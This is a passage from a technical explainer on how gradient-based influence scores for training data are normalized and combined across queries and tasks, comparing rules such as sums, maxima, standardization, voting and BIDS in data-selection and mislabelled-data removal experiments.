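Chang and colleagues' single-step experiments test the objection in language models, since they do not limit how much a document can change the model. If long gradients meant large real effects, documents chosen by inner product should have raised the probability of the correct answer more than documents chosen with normalized gradients. They raised it less on both collections, and hardly at all on C4. Chang and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and conclude that normalization removes noise from the estimates.

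That explanation is plausible because these methods compress each gradient with a random projection, which introduces errors that grow with the gradient's length. For a plain projection to 65,536 numbers, the size that TrackStar uses, the typical error in an inner product is about 1/256 of the product of the two lengths. An irrelevant document whose gradient is 50 times as long as usual will therefore often score as high as an ordinary document with a cosine of 0.2. In a collection of 365 million passages, a few thousand such documents could fill the top of every list.

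However, the test may understate what long gradients do during a full training run. The training steps used Adafactor, an optimizer that in its standard form caps the size of an update, so a very long gradient may not have produced a correspondingly long step. Each step also used a single document, whereas ordinary training combines the gradients of a whole batch before the update, and a document with a long gradient influences the direction of that update more. The experiment still shows that raw scores poorly predict what one such single-document step does.

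The objection is weaker still when the aim is to remove documents. A gradient taken at the end of training reflects what the model could still learn from a document, not what it has already learned. The 150 handwritten zeros had short gradients because the model already fit them well, yet a model trained without them would have had no zeros to learn from. When choosing what to train on next, however, a short gradient is a fair sign that the model has little left to learn from the document.

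One can also divide by only part of the length. Yu and colleagues write the inner product and the cosine as one formula, which divides the inner product by the product of the two norms raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 gives the inner product, and 1 gives the cosine. They tested only those two values, but values in between are also possible. In the four-document example, A ranks above D once the exponent passes about 0.14, and B does so at about 0.74. An intermediate exponent would keep some credit for a large effect while limiting the advantage of long gradients, though it adds another setting to tune by retraining.

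Normalization can also remove too much when the aim is to study a capability rather than a single answer. Besides dividing by the norm, TrackStar reduces the weight of gradient components that all the queries in a task share. This improved the mean reciprocal rank on Wikipedia from 0.295 to 0.365, because many of those components came from the common wording of the prompts. But the queries may also share components that come from the skill being studied. If a hundred addition problems all depend on one procedure for carrying digits, the correction could suppress the documents that teach it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of which components to suppress is somewhat subjective, and they left this correction out when they traced arithmetic and story-writing.

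## Why can a few queries or tasks outweigh the rest?

Normalizing the documents rescales the rows of the influence matrix, but the scores in some columns can still be much larger than those in others. Query scale is the typical size of the scores in one query's column. It doesn't affect the order of the documents for that query, but it sets the query's weight when scores are summed and determines which queries supply the highest scores when the maximum is taken.

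In the four-document example, making query 1's gradient ten times as long changes the order by sum from D, A, B, C to B, C, D, A, which is the order for query 1 alone. Ranks and votes stay the same, and so does the order by maximum, but only because query 1 already supplied every document's highest score. Multiplying the fourth column by ten instead changes the order by maximum from B, C, D, A to A, D, B, C.

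Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, prove the single-query result for search systems that compare a query vector with document vectors. For one query, normalizing only the document gives the same ranking as the cosine, and normalizing only the query gives the same ranking as the plain inner product. Adding up several queries breaks both equivalences. With the lengthened gradient for query 1, the sums give four different orders:

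| Normalization | Order by sum |
|---|---|
| Neither | B, C, D, A |
| Queries only | D, A, B, C |
| Documents only | B, A, C, D |
| Both | A, B, D, C |

### Where the differences come from

Queries can have long gradients for the same reasons documents can. A target answer with probability 0.02 produces a gradient at the logits about 98 times as long as one with probability 0.99. Answer length matters too, since summing over tokens usually gives more weight to long answers and averaging usually gives more to short ones. Chang and colleagues sum over the answer's tokens, and LESS averages over them.

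*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) corrects for both the length of the model's answer and the model's confidence in it by dividing influence by the answer's information in nats. An answer with probability p carries −log p nats, which is also its total loss, so the result is roughly the share of the loss that a document accounts for. On this measure, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, single documents usually had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The correction for confidence slightly overshoots. By the logit calculation above, the answer with probability 0.99 would now have about four times the weight of the one with probability 0.02.

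Queries can have columns of scores that differ in size even when all gradients have the same length, because some queries' gradients point in directions that many training documents share. *ICONS* scales every gradient to length 1, but the spread of its scores differs more than sixfold between tasks.

Tasks with more queries also get more weight in a plain average. Xia and colleagues use 285 queries for MMLU, 69 for BBH and 9 for TyDiQA. If these were pooled, a plain average would give MMLU 79% of the weight and TyDiQA 2.5%, even if every query's scores had the same scale. Equal numbers of queries don't guarantee equal weight either. Dai and colleagues drew the same number from each benchmark and still found large differences in scale, both between benchmarks and within them, which they suggest may be due to answer length.

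*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a total can be when some queries have much larger scores than others. Computing exact influence takes one backward pass through the whole training run per query, but a single pass can measure any weighted combination of queries. The paper's two methods therefore estimate the matrix of influence scores for many queries from a few passes. MAGE tries to minimize the total squared error, which weights each query by the sum of its squared scores, while SPELL tries to weight all queries equally.

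With 100 passes for 500 test images, MAGE captured about 97% of the total squared size of the exact scores. The estimates were then tested by removing random 1% subsets of the training images, retraining, and comparing the predicted and actual changes in loss for each query. MAGE's average rank correlation was only 0.34. SPELL captured about 38% of the squared size but reached 0.45, and the exact scores reached 0.91. A matrix of estimates can therefore capture nearly all of the total squared size and still be poor for most queries, probably because a minority of queries hold most of that size. The pattern was milder for a language model with 92 million parameters, where MAGE captured 72% and reached 0.43, and SPELL captured 47% and reached 0.55.

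### Putting the columns on a common scale

Dividing each column by the norm of its query gradient removes any difference in gradient length but leaves the other differences between the gradients.

Column standardization deals with those as well. For document i and query j, Dai and colleagues compute

standardized score = (sᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the column over all documents. Every column then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *ICONS* tests a version that standardizes each task's average scores instead of each query's.

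*ICONS* also tests dividing each task's scores by their sum over documents. This is reasonable for quantities that are always positive, such as counts, but influence scores can be positive or negative. If the sum is negative, the division reverses the column's order and puts the most harmful document first. If the sum is close to zero because positive and negative scores cancel, the column gets a very large weight. Both happen in the example, where the original column sums are 20, −2, 9 and −3. The table shows the sums after each correction, starting from the matrix with the longer gradient for query 1.

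| Correction | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 87 | 54 | 37 | B, C, D, A |
| Divide by query gradient norm | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | D, A, B, C |
| Column standardization | 0.53 | −0.28 | −1.52 | 1.27 | D, A, B, C |
| Divide by column sum | −1.34 | 1.17 | 5.52 | −1.35 | C, B, A, D |

Dividing by the column sum reverses the order that the other two corrections give. The same problem can arise with real tasks. *ICONS* reports negative mean influence for two of its tasks, POPE and GQA, so its formula as written would reverse the scores for both. GQA's mean is also closer to zero than POPE's, so the formula would give GQA's reversed scores about 19 times the weight of the scores for MME, a task with a clearly positive mean. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids both the reversal and the excess weight, and it restores the order D, A, B, C in the toy example.

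### What subtracting the mean does

Of the two steps in standardization, only dividing by σⱼ can change how documents rank by sum. Subtracting the column means lowers every document's sum by the same amount. In the original example that amount is 6, and the sums become 4 for D, 2 for A, 0 for B and −6 for C.

Subtracting each query's mean changes the ranking when documents are ranked by their maximum score. The original maxima are 9 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D and 2 for A. After subtraction they are 4 for B, 3.5 for D and 2.75 for both A and C. C falls from second place to a tie for last because its 6 came from query 1, where the mean score is 5.

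Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. The subtraction favors documents that are unusually good for a query and discounts help that most of the corpus provides. It also moves the zero point, so a negative score now means "below average" instead of "harmful". For example, A helps on query 1 but has a standardized score of −1.10 there. The raw scores are therefore still needed for discarding harmful documents.

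Dai and colleagues standardize scores so that documents with similar positions in different columns get similar values. This works if the columns have similarly shaped distributions. Suppose only one document out of 100,000 has a nonzero score for a query. Its standardized score is about 316, whether its raw score was 9 or 0.0009. If another query's scores follow a normal distribution, its top document will have a standardized score of about 4.4, so the first query still dominates a sum or a maximum. Ranks avoid this problem because the top document in each column gets the same rank.

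Standardization also depends on which documents are in the pool. One document with a very large score on query 1 raises σ₁, which reduces that query's weight for every other document. A measure of spread that resists outliers, such as the median distance from the median, would help in dense columns, but it is zero in a column where most scores are zero.

### Equal weight per task

The usual remedy for unequal numbers of queries is to average the scores within each task and then add the averages. A query in a task with m queries then has weight 1/m, so adding queries to a task no longer increases the task's influence on the ranking.

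This still doesn't give the tasks equal effect, even if one standardizes every column first. Averages over similar queries keep their size, while averages over dissimilar queries shrink. For m standardized columns with an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the task's average is

√[(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m]

If a task has 25 queries with standardized scores, the standard deviation of their average is 0.2 when the queries' scores are uncorrelated and 0.65 when their average correlation is 0.4. The task with correlated queries therefore has more than three times the weight in a sum across tasks. Standardizing again after averaging, as the task-level version in *ICONS* does, removes this difference. But the averages for a task with varied queries may differ little because no document helps with much of the task, and then the second standardization mostly magnifies noise.

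### Which rules survive which changes

The table shows whether a rule's ranking is guaranteed to stay the same after each of three changes to the raw scores. Rescaling a row multiplies all of one document's scores by a positive number, as happens when the document's gradient has a larger norm. Rescaling a column does the same to all the scores on one query. Shifting a column adds the same number to every score on one query.

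| Rule | Rescaling a row | Rescaling a column | Shifting a column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum | No | No | No |
| Mean rank, best rank, votes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Count of positive scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of cosines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum or maximum after column standardization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum after dividing by column sums | No | Yes | No |

For cosines, the table assumes that the rescaling comes from a longer gradient, so the norm in the denominator grows with the score. Two corrections can be combined, but the order matters. Dividing by document norms and then standardizing the columns protects against rescaling of both rows and columns. Standardizing first does not, because a document with a long gradient has already affected every column's mean and standard deviation.

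### Components that all the queries share

None of these corrections helps when a task's queries share something unrelated to the capability. If every prompt uses the same template, every query gradient has a component for that template, and documents that match the template score high for every query. Averaging makes this worse because the shared component adds up while the parts specific to each query partly cancel.

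Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how much of this shared component comes from answer format. They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven formats, including true or false, lettered options and JSON, and compared the gradients for the answers in eight models. After a correction for noise, the average cosine similarity was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format and near zero for the same benchmark in different classes of format.

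The same bias appears in the training sets that LESS selected. Compared with the candidate pool, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selection for BBH. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the right format may improve a benchmark score. Their result is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a document teaches the skill.

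TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, reduces shared components with a task-specific curvature correction. It multiplies each compressed gradient by R^(−1/2) before normalizing it, where

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_train is the sum of each training gradient times its own transpose, so it is large in directions where training gradients are large. R_eval is the same sum over the task's query gradients. A direction that is strong in all the queries, such as the template's, has a large entry in R, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks that direction.

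For example, suppose the first component of a gradient represents the template and the second represents a fact. Two queries have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), so R_eval, averaged over them, is 100 for the template and 1 for the fact. If R_train is 1 for both components and λ is 0.9, R is 90.1 for the template and 1 for the fact, and the correction divides the template component by about 9.5. Before the correction, a document that only matches the template, with gradient (1, 0), has a cosine of 0.995 with the first query, and a document that also states the fact, with gradient (1, 1), has a cosine of 0.77. After the correction, the cosines are 0.73 and 0.76, so the document that states the fact ranks higher.

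Chang and colleagues mix the two matrices because R_eval alone would magnify directions that are rare in the queries, and with few queries it might not be invertible. They choose λ so that the correction reduces roughly the 1,000 strongest task components out of 65,536. This gave λ = 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients. On Wikipedia, the mixed matrix clearly improved the ranking of passages that state the fact, but it barely increased the retrieved documents' effect on the model, raising the average gain in the correct answer's probability only from 0.87% to 0.90%.

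It is also less useful when the scores will be averaged over the queries. In the example, the document that states the first fact has a corrected cosine of −0.61 with the second query, so its average is 0.08, compared with 0.73 for the template document. Chang and colleagues note that R_eval can also be built from other examples, which is more promising for a capability. Using prompts with the same template but unrelated questions would downweight the template and leave the skill largely unaffected.

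### When unequal weights are wanted

Dividing each column by σⱼ gives the queries equal weight in the combined score, which suits some goals but not others. The sum becomes the influence on a weighted total of the losses, in which the loss on query j has weight 1/σⱼ. If the goal is the lowest average loss, the raw scores are the better choice, because a query whose loss can change a lot has a larger effect on the average.

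Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, recommending the scale-weighted objective for finding the data that drives a model's behaviour overall and equal weights for predicting how each answer would change if data were removed.

The small scale of a query's scores can also be informative. If the model already answers a query with near certainty, the query's gradient is small and training on it would help little. Standardization would give that query as much weight as one the model fails, and much of what it magnified could be estimation error. A lower weight makes sense for selecting training data but not for removing a capability, because the dangerous questions a model answers most confidently have the smallest gradients.

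Weights can also reflect how often users will ask each kind of question, or how much harm an answer could do. It is better to set these explicitly than to leave them to answer length and confidence. One can first put the columns on a common scale and then multiply each by a chosen weight wⱼ:

score for document i = w₁ sᵢ₁/σ₁ + … + wₘ sᵢₘ/σₘ

If query 1 in the example should have three times the weight of the others, B moves from third place to first. The scores are then 8.7 for B, 5.9 for D, 5.3 for C and 4.4 for A.

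## How much does the rule change the data selected and the model trained on it?

Two studies from 2025 trained models on data selected by different rules. Dai and colleagues used text, and *ICONS* used examples combining images and text. Both followed LESS to compute influence scores, then combined the same scores in several ways. In each study, the best rule beat the worst by a little over 3% of the score of a model trained on all the data, and some rules did no better than random selection.

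### Six rules on one pool of text

Dai and colleagues selected training data from UltraInteract, which has about 288,000 examples in coding, mathematics and logical reasoning. They drew 50 queries from each of seven benchmarks, so their influence matrix had 350 columns. HumanEval and MBPP test coding, GSM-Plus and MATH test mathematics, BBH tests logical inference, and MMLU tests knowledge. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as to answer in a particular format.

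They kept the top 5%, 10% or 15% of the examples under each rule and trained Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, for two passes over the selection. They repeated the whole procedure with Mistral-7B. The table gives the average score over the seven benchmarks.

| Rule | Llama 5% | Llama 10% | Llama 15% | Mistral 5% | Mistral 10% | Mistral 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
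| Task-wise maximum | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| Sampling by task-wise maximum | 43.6 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| Sum | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Query-wise maximum | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 42.0 |
| Query-wise maximum, standardized columns | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

The task-wise maximum is the rule from LESS, with each benchmark as a task. The sampling rule draws documents at random but is more likely to pick those with a higher task-wise maximum. BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection) is the study's proposed method.

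The four rules that use raw scores did not rank consistently. With Llama, all four did worse than random selection at the 15% budget. With Mistral, at every budget, the task-wise maximum did better than random selection and the sum did worse. Standardizing the columns had a steadier effect, raising the query-wise maximum's score in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.3 points and by 0.6 on average. The extra step in BIDS added another 0.4 on average and never lowered the score.

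DEITA selects data without using the queries. It rates each example for complexity and quality, then removes near-duplicates. At the 10% budget with Llama, it scored 45.3, higher than any of the four rules that use raw influence scores.

Dai and colleagues published the final version of the paper in November 2025. For the rules that were already in the January preprint, the Llama averages are unchanged. The new material includes the sampling rule, more complete Mistral results, comparisons with DEITA and another method, and an analysis of answer length.

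### Why MMLU drew the most documents

Under the task-wise maximum at the 10% budget, 9,304 of the 28,857 selected documents had their highest average influence on MMLU, and only 280 on IFEval. Yet the trained model scored 64.7 on MMLU, slightly below the 64.9 from random selection, and gained 1.5 points on IFEval. The imbalance in the selection was worse with Mistral, where MMLU accounted for more than half of the documents.

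The cause is the size of the scores. Dai and colleagues averaged each column of the matrix over all the candidates, and MMLU had the highest average of the seven benchmarks. Averages also differed between queries within a benchmark. In IFEval, the gap between the highest and lowest query averages exceeded 0.0025, although the highest average for any query in any benchmark was about 0.001. Gradient length can't explain these differences, because LESS uses cosine influence. The task-wise maximum compares the averages directly, so a document that is ordinary for MMLU can outrank one that is excellent for HumanEval.

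MMLU also has the shortest answers of the seven benchmarks. Excluding IFEval, which did not fit the pattern, average influence and answer length had a correlation of −0.77 across the benchmarks. Across single queries, the correlation was only −0.08. With six data points, a correlation at least as strong as −0.77 in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and that figure does not account for the choice to exclude IFEval. Dai and colleagues regard length as a partial explanation. The effect of answer format that Kim and colleagues measured is another possible explanation, since MMLU's answers are letters.

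Selecting documents with high influence on MMLU did not raise the MMLU score, apparently because the pool contained little that could improve it. At the 10% budget, every selection method in the study scored between 64.6 and 65.1 on MMLU, and training for one pass over the full dataset gave 64.1. Under the query-wise maximum, only 742 of the selected documents had their highest single score on an MMLU query, and the model scored 65.0. Going from 9,304 documents to 742 thus did not visibly lower the score, although the two counts use slightly different definitions.

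That drop also shows how much depends on averaging within tasks. A likely reason is that MMLU's queries resemble each other, so a document that scores fairly well on one scores fairly well on many and keeps a high average. Documents with extreme scores on single queries were more common for the other benchmarks. Standardizing the columns brought the number for MMLU back up to 2,268.

### How BIDS chooses the next document

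BIDS first standardizes every column, then builds the selection one document at a time. If aᵢⱼ is document i's standardized score on query j, its value at each step is

value of i = maximum over queries j of [aᵢⱼ − average of aₖⱼ over the documents k selected so far]

BIDS adds the document with the highest value, updates the averages and repeats until the budget runs out. Queries on which the selection is still weak have low averages, so documents that score well on them gain a large advantage.

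In the four-document example, BIDS selects B first because B's standardized score of 1.46 on query 1 is the highest in the table. On query 3, B scores −1.50 and C scores 1.27, so C's value is 2.77. BIDS adds C next because D's value is only 1.85 and A's is 1.39. But C has the lowest scores of any document on queries 2 and 4, and B and C together harm both. BIDS takes a maximum, so like the simpler maximum rules, it does not penalize harm.

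The subtraction discourages repetition at first, but less as the selection grows. Just after BIDS has chosen B, an exact copy of B has a value of zero, and any document that scores higher than B on some query ranks above the copy. Once the selection holds 10,000 documents, adding one more hardly changes the averages, so a second copy has almost the same value as the first. From then on, BIDS behaves much like the standardized maximum with a slowly changing amount subtracted from each query's score.

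The handicap changed the selection moderately. At the 10% budget with Llama, the number of selected documents whose highest score was on an IFEval query rose from 4,456 to 5,665, while the number for MATH fell from 4,776 to 3,827. The model's MATH score fell only from 25.2 to 25.1, which suggests that many of the dropped documents were redundant.

### How much of the gain comes from one benchmark

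The per-benchmark results that Dai and colleagues give for Llama show that IFEval supplies about two-thirds of BIDS's lead over random selection at the 10% budget. BIDS scored 23.4 there and random selection 17.8. Leaving IFEval out changes the comparison considerably:

| Selection of 10%, Llama | All seven benchmarks | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| Task-wise maximum | 44.4 | 48.6 |
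| Sum | 44.6 | 48.5 |
| Query-wise maximum | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Query-wise maximum, standardized columns | 45.6 | 49.4 |
| BIDS | 46.0 | 49.8 |

Standardization still improves the query-wise maximum by 0.7 points, but only enough to match random selection. At the 15% budget, random selection beats BIDS on the six remaining benchmarks, 50.3 to 50.0.

The same caution applies to the paper's claim that 15% of the data can outperform all of it. After four passes over the BIDS selection, Llama averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 after one pass over the full dataset and 46.7 after four. Without IFEval, the BIDS model averaged 51.0 and the model trained for one pass on the full dataset averaged 51.8. In one example from the paper, a Mistral model trained on the full dataset was asked to reply with only a block of JSON but wrote out numbered steps, as many UltraInteract answers do. The model trained on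 the BIDS selection returned the JSON. So part of the benefit on IFEval may come from training less on one rigid format.

Chance could also account for some of the smaller gaps. The random baseline averages two random selections, and the IFEval scores are medians of three rounds of answers, but the training details list no repeated runs for the selections made by the rules. HumanEval is an especially coarse measure. Its scores for single models are all multiples of 1/114, presumably because 50 of its 164 problems served as queries, leaving 114 for testing. Solving one more problem therefore raises the seven-benchmark average by 0.13, so BIDS's lead of 0.4 over the standardized maximum equals the effect of solving about three more HumanEval problems.

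The consistency across budgets and models is stronger evidence for standardization than any single gap, but weaker than six independent experiments would provide. The three budgets for each model share one influence matrix, and each rule's 5% selection is contained in its 10% selection.

### Voting among ten tasks

*ICONS* starts from LLaVA-665K, about 665,000 training examples for models that answer questions about images. For each of ten tasks, it averages each example's influence over the task's queries, which number from 84 to 1,164 depending on the task. It then applies different rules to the ten averages. Each rule selects 20% of the examples, and LLaVA-v1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, trains on them for one pass. *ICONS* measures success by the model's score on each task as a percentage of the score after training on all the data, averaged over the ten tasks.

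| Rule over tasks | Reported average | Average recomputed from the task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Best rank | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Sum after standardization | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Round robin | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Sum | 96.4 | 95.1 |
| Maximum | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Random selection | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Sum after dividing by column sums | 95.3 | 95.3 |

For three of the rules, the average reported in the paper differs from the average of its task scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which matters because the rules score close together. If the task scores are right, the plain sum and the maximum did worse than random selection, and the standardized sum only equalled it. Voting has the highest average with either set of figures.

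The study also gives an idea of how much any rule could gain. It includes ten models, each trained on the 20% of examples with the highest influence on a single task. On their own tasks, these models averaged 100.0% of full-data performance. A single selection has to serve all ten tasks, so this average is a reasonable target, though not a strict limit. Random selection falls 4.2 points short of it, and voting closes about two-thirds of that gap.

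MME, a test of visual perception, has the most widely spread influence scores of the tasks for which the paper gives figures, so it has the most weight among them in a plain sum. As with MMLU, this weight did not improve the task's score. The plain sum produced the lowest MME score of any rule, 1,422, while random selection and the standardized sum both reached 1,483.

Dividing by column sums gave the lowest reported average because of TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, where this rule scored 43.5 and every other rule scored at least 54.5. On the other nine tasks it averaged 97.6%, behind only voting. The formula as written would reverse the rankings for POPE and GQA, but the results don't clearly show a reversal. The model scored 87.1 on POPE, second only to voting, and 59.1 on GQA, half a point below the plain sum. Either the code differed from the printed formula, or selecting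 the wrong examples for POPE and GQA did less damage than expected.

### How secure is the lead for voting?

Voting had the highest score of the seven rules on eight of the ten tasks. *ICONS* attributes the weaker results of best rank and round robin to LLaVA-W Bench, which tests open-ended answers and has different influence rankings from the other tasks. Both rules reserve places for the top examples of every task, even an unusual one. Best rank scored higher than voting on LLaVA-W Bench (68.4 to 66.1) but lower on the other nine tasks.

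That explanation makes it puzzling that voting did so well on MMBench, a multiple-choice test with an English and a Chinese version. Voting gave the highest scores on both versions, and every other rule did worse on them than random selection. But voting should be the rule most likely to select too few examples for a task that shares few of its best examples with other tasks, a risk the paper acknowledges, and MMBench's best examples are almost entirely different from GQA's.

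The experiment with repeated runs covers only voting and random selection. Over three runs, voting averaged 98.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and random selection averaged 95.8 with a standard deviation of 2.7. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the 2.8-point lead is weak evidence at best that voting is better. Voting leads best rank by 1.5 points, which is about as large as voting's own variation between runs.

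Other experiments in the paper give better evidence that voting beats random selection. With 20% of a smaller collection, Vision-Flan, voting reached 99.8% of full-data performance and random selection reached 91.6%. With 20% of Cambrian-7M, which has about 7 million examples, the figures were 98.8% and 95.4%. On eight more benchmarks not used in the selection, the model trained on the LLaVA-665K examples chosen by voting averaged 101.6%, compared with 91.8% for random selection. None of these tests included the other aggregation rules, so the gains could come from the influence scores as much as from the vote.

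Another comparison kept the vote but replaced the influence scores with the similarity between the model's internal representations of two examples. Voting then reached only 95.2%, a loss of 3.4 points. Replacing the vote with a plain sum lost about as much, judging by the task scores, so a good rule couldn't make up for poor scores here.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies test the sum and the task-wise maximum, and neither rule wins consistently. Dai and colleagues used the same number of queries for each benchmark, so their sum over queries ranks documents exactly as a sum of task averages would. In their Llama experiments, the task-wise maximum was 0.3 points behind the sum at the smallest budget and 0.3 ahead at the largest. With Mistral, it was ahead by 0.6 to 1.2 points. In *ICONS*, it was 0.3 points behind according to the reported averages but about 0.4 ahead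 according to the task scores.

Only Dai and colleagues also applied a rule to single queries, skipping the average within each task. This raised Llama's score by 0.3 and 0.6 points at the two smaller budgets but lowered Mistral's by 1.3 points at the 5% budget. *ICONS* always averages within tasks first, so its results can't show whether that step helps.

Standardization helped in both studies, although they standardized different things. Dai and colleagues rescale each query's column before taking a maximum, and *ICONS* rescales each task's averages before adding them. The gain in *ICONS* was 0.4 points as reported, or 0.8 when calculated from the task scores, which is similar in size to the gains for Llama at the larger budgets.

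The two studies prefer opposite approaches. Voting rewards examples that are useful for many tasks, even if they are outstanding for none, while BIDS rewards an example for a single high score on a neglected query. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear which would perform better on the same data.

The choice of tasks may explain why each method did well in its own setting. Dai and colleagues chose benchmarks that overlap as little as possible in the capabilities they test. The tasks in *ICONS* share far more of their useful examples, and voting can only find widely useful examples if enough of them exist. If the ten rankings in *ICONS* were unrelated, only about 3% of examples would be in the top fifth for five or more tasks. But the cut-off for selecting 20% of the examples was five votes, which implies that nearly a fifth had at least that many.

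The two studies also average their benchmark results differently. This affects how the methods rank because benchmark scores, like influence scores, can differ in scale. Dai and colleagues average the raw scores, and by that measure random selection beats both the sum and the task-wise maximum with Llama at the 10% budget. If we instead divide each score by the score from training for one pass over the full dataset, as *ICONS* does for its own tasks, random selection comes last with 95.2%, behind the task-wise maximum (95.5%), the sum (96.5%) and BIDS (100.8%). Most of the change comes from IFEval, where scores are low and a gain of a few points is large in relative terms.

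### How different are the selected sets?

Neither study reports how many of the same documents two rules select. This overlap would help readers judge the results, because a difference in performance between the trained models is more likely to be chance if the rules select nearly the same documents.

In Dai and colleagues' counts, switching from the standardized maximum to BIDS raised the number of documents for four benchmarks by 2,094 in total and lowered the number for the other three by the same amount. If each document counts towards the same benchmark in both selections, at least 2,094 of the 28,857 documents (7%) must differ. The true figure could be much higher, because the counts don't change when one document replaces another for the same benchmark.

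Judging by the vote counts in *ICONS*, voting and best rank seem to use rather different criteria to select examples. About 28% of the collection is in the top 5% for at least one task, and best rank selects only 20%, so every example it selects must be in the top 5% for some task. Voting selects an example that never ranks higher than the top 20% if it reaches that level on about five tasks. However, many examples may meet both criteria.

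The paper reports how much the top fifths for different tasks overlap. Those for the English and Chinese versions of MMBench share 67.4% of their examples, and those for POPE and GQA share 60.2%. Those for English MMBench and GQA share only 3.3%, although two random fifths would share about 20%, so choosing the top fifth for one of these tasks leaves out nearly all of the top fifth for the other.

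The paper also reports that the selection made by voting shares between 3.3% and 24.2% of its examples with each task's own top fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the method. If every selected example has at least five of the ten votes, the selection must share, on average, at least half its examples with a task's top fifth. So at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or mean something else.

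Comparing rules on an existing matrix takes little computing. Dai and colleagues report that BIDS runs in under a minute on one GPU with a matrix of about 800 megabytes. Computing the gradients for *ICONS* took about an hour on 100 GPUs, while the voting step took less than a minute on one. Most of the computing needed to test another rule goes into training a model on the data it selects, and measuring how much the selections overlap first would show whether that training is worthwhile.

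### Round robin and the choice of queries

Round robin did worse than both voting and best rank in *ICONS*, but it did best in the pilot experiments of *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. The second result may not carry over to influence scores, because that paper's main method, RDS+, compares the model's internal representations instead of its gradients.

RDS+ used round robin to select training data from the pool for Tülu 3, an openly released language model. The model trained on that data outperformed both the official version of Tülu 3 at the same stage of training and models trained on random selections. This is a demanding test of the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because people assembled the official model's data mixture in another way.

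The same paper shows how much the choice of queries can matter. It used RDS+ to select 326,000 examples from the larger pool for Tülu 2, an earlier model, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. The average was 50.9 with queries from the target tasks. It was 50.4 with queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, though one benchmark rose from 45.6 to 59.4 and most of the others fell. It was 47.8 with queries from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. This is 3.1 points below the average for target-task queries, a larger gap than any between two rules in the experiments of Dai and colleagues.

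## How well do combined rankings find the documents whose removal matters?

A ranking has to find more of the relevant documents when the goal is to remove data than when it is to select data. Training on the top 5% can produce a good model even if the ranking misses many useful documents. But making a model lose a capability requires finding nearly all the documents that support it, because the model can learn the same thing from any that remain. The direct evidence comes from tests that retrain a model without the documents a ranking picks out and compare the result with retraining without the same number of randomly chosen documents.

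### Averages, ranks and votes on mislabelled data

Planting bad examples makes such a test easier to interpret, because the experimenters know which ones should be removed. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* reports an experiment of this kind on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. For each task, the researchers took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned a model, scored every example against 500 validation queries, removed the 30% that ranked lowest and fine-tuned again from the original starting point. They did this with ten random seeds on each of four models, ranging from RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) to Mistral 7B.

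Of 4,500 examples, 900 have wrong labels. The cut removes 1,350 examples, so a perfect ranking would remove every wrong label. Random removal leaves the share of wrong labels at 20%. A ranking that removes 60% of the wrong labels lowers that share to about 11%.

The researchers combined the scores by averaging, by summing ranks, and by positional votes counted from the bottom of each list. On Mistral 7B, voting improved the results for TracIn and DataInf on most tasks and layers, with no statistically significant losses, but made cosine influence worse. A configuration's win rate is the share of matched comparisons, on the same task and seed, in which it beats another configuration. DataInf on the first eight layers reached a win rate of 0.84 with voting, up from 0.69 in the comparison that used only averages.

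The advantage was less clear elsewhere. For DataInf on Llama-3.2 1B, summed ranks did slightly better than votes. On RoBERTa-Large, averaged DataInf scores from all layers had a win rate of 0.66, the same as the best configuration that used ranks. The test for single tasks was also lenient, since it counted a difference of more than 1% as significant if p < 0.1. Even if two rules were equally good, about one comparison in ten would have p < 0.1 by chance, and each model had dozens of comparisons.

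With averaging, no influence method beat random removal on Llama-3.2 1B, even when the method discarded a large share of the wrong labels. Many mislabelled examples were at the top of the ranking, among the supposedly most helpful, and many others were at the bottom. A wrong label usually produces a large gradient, which can push an example's scores far from zero in either direction. Removing the bottom 30% therefore removes only some of the errors, along with useful examples.

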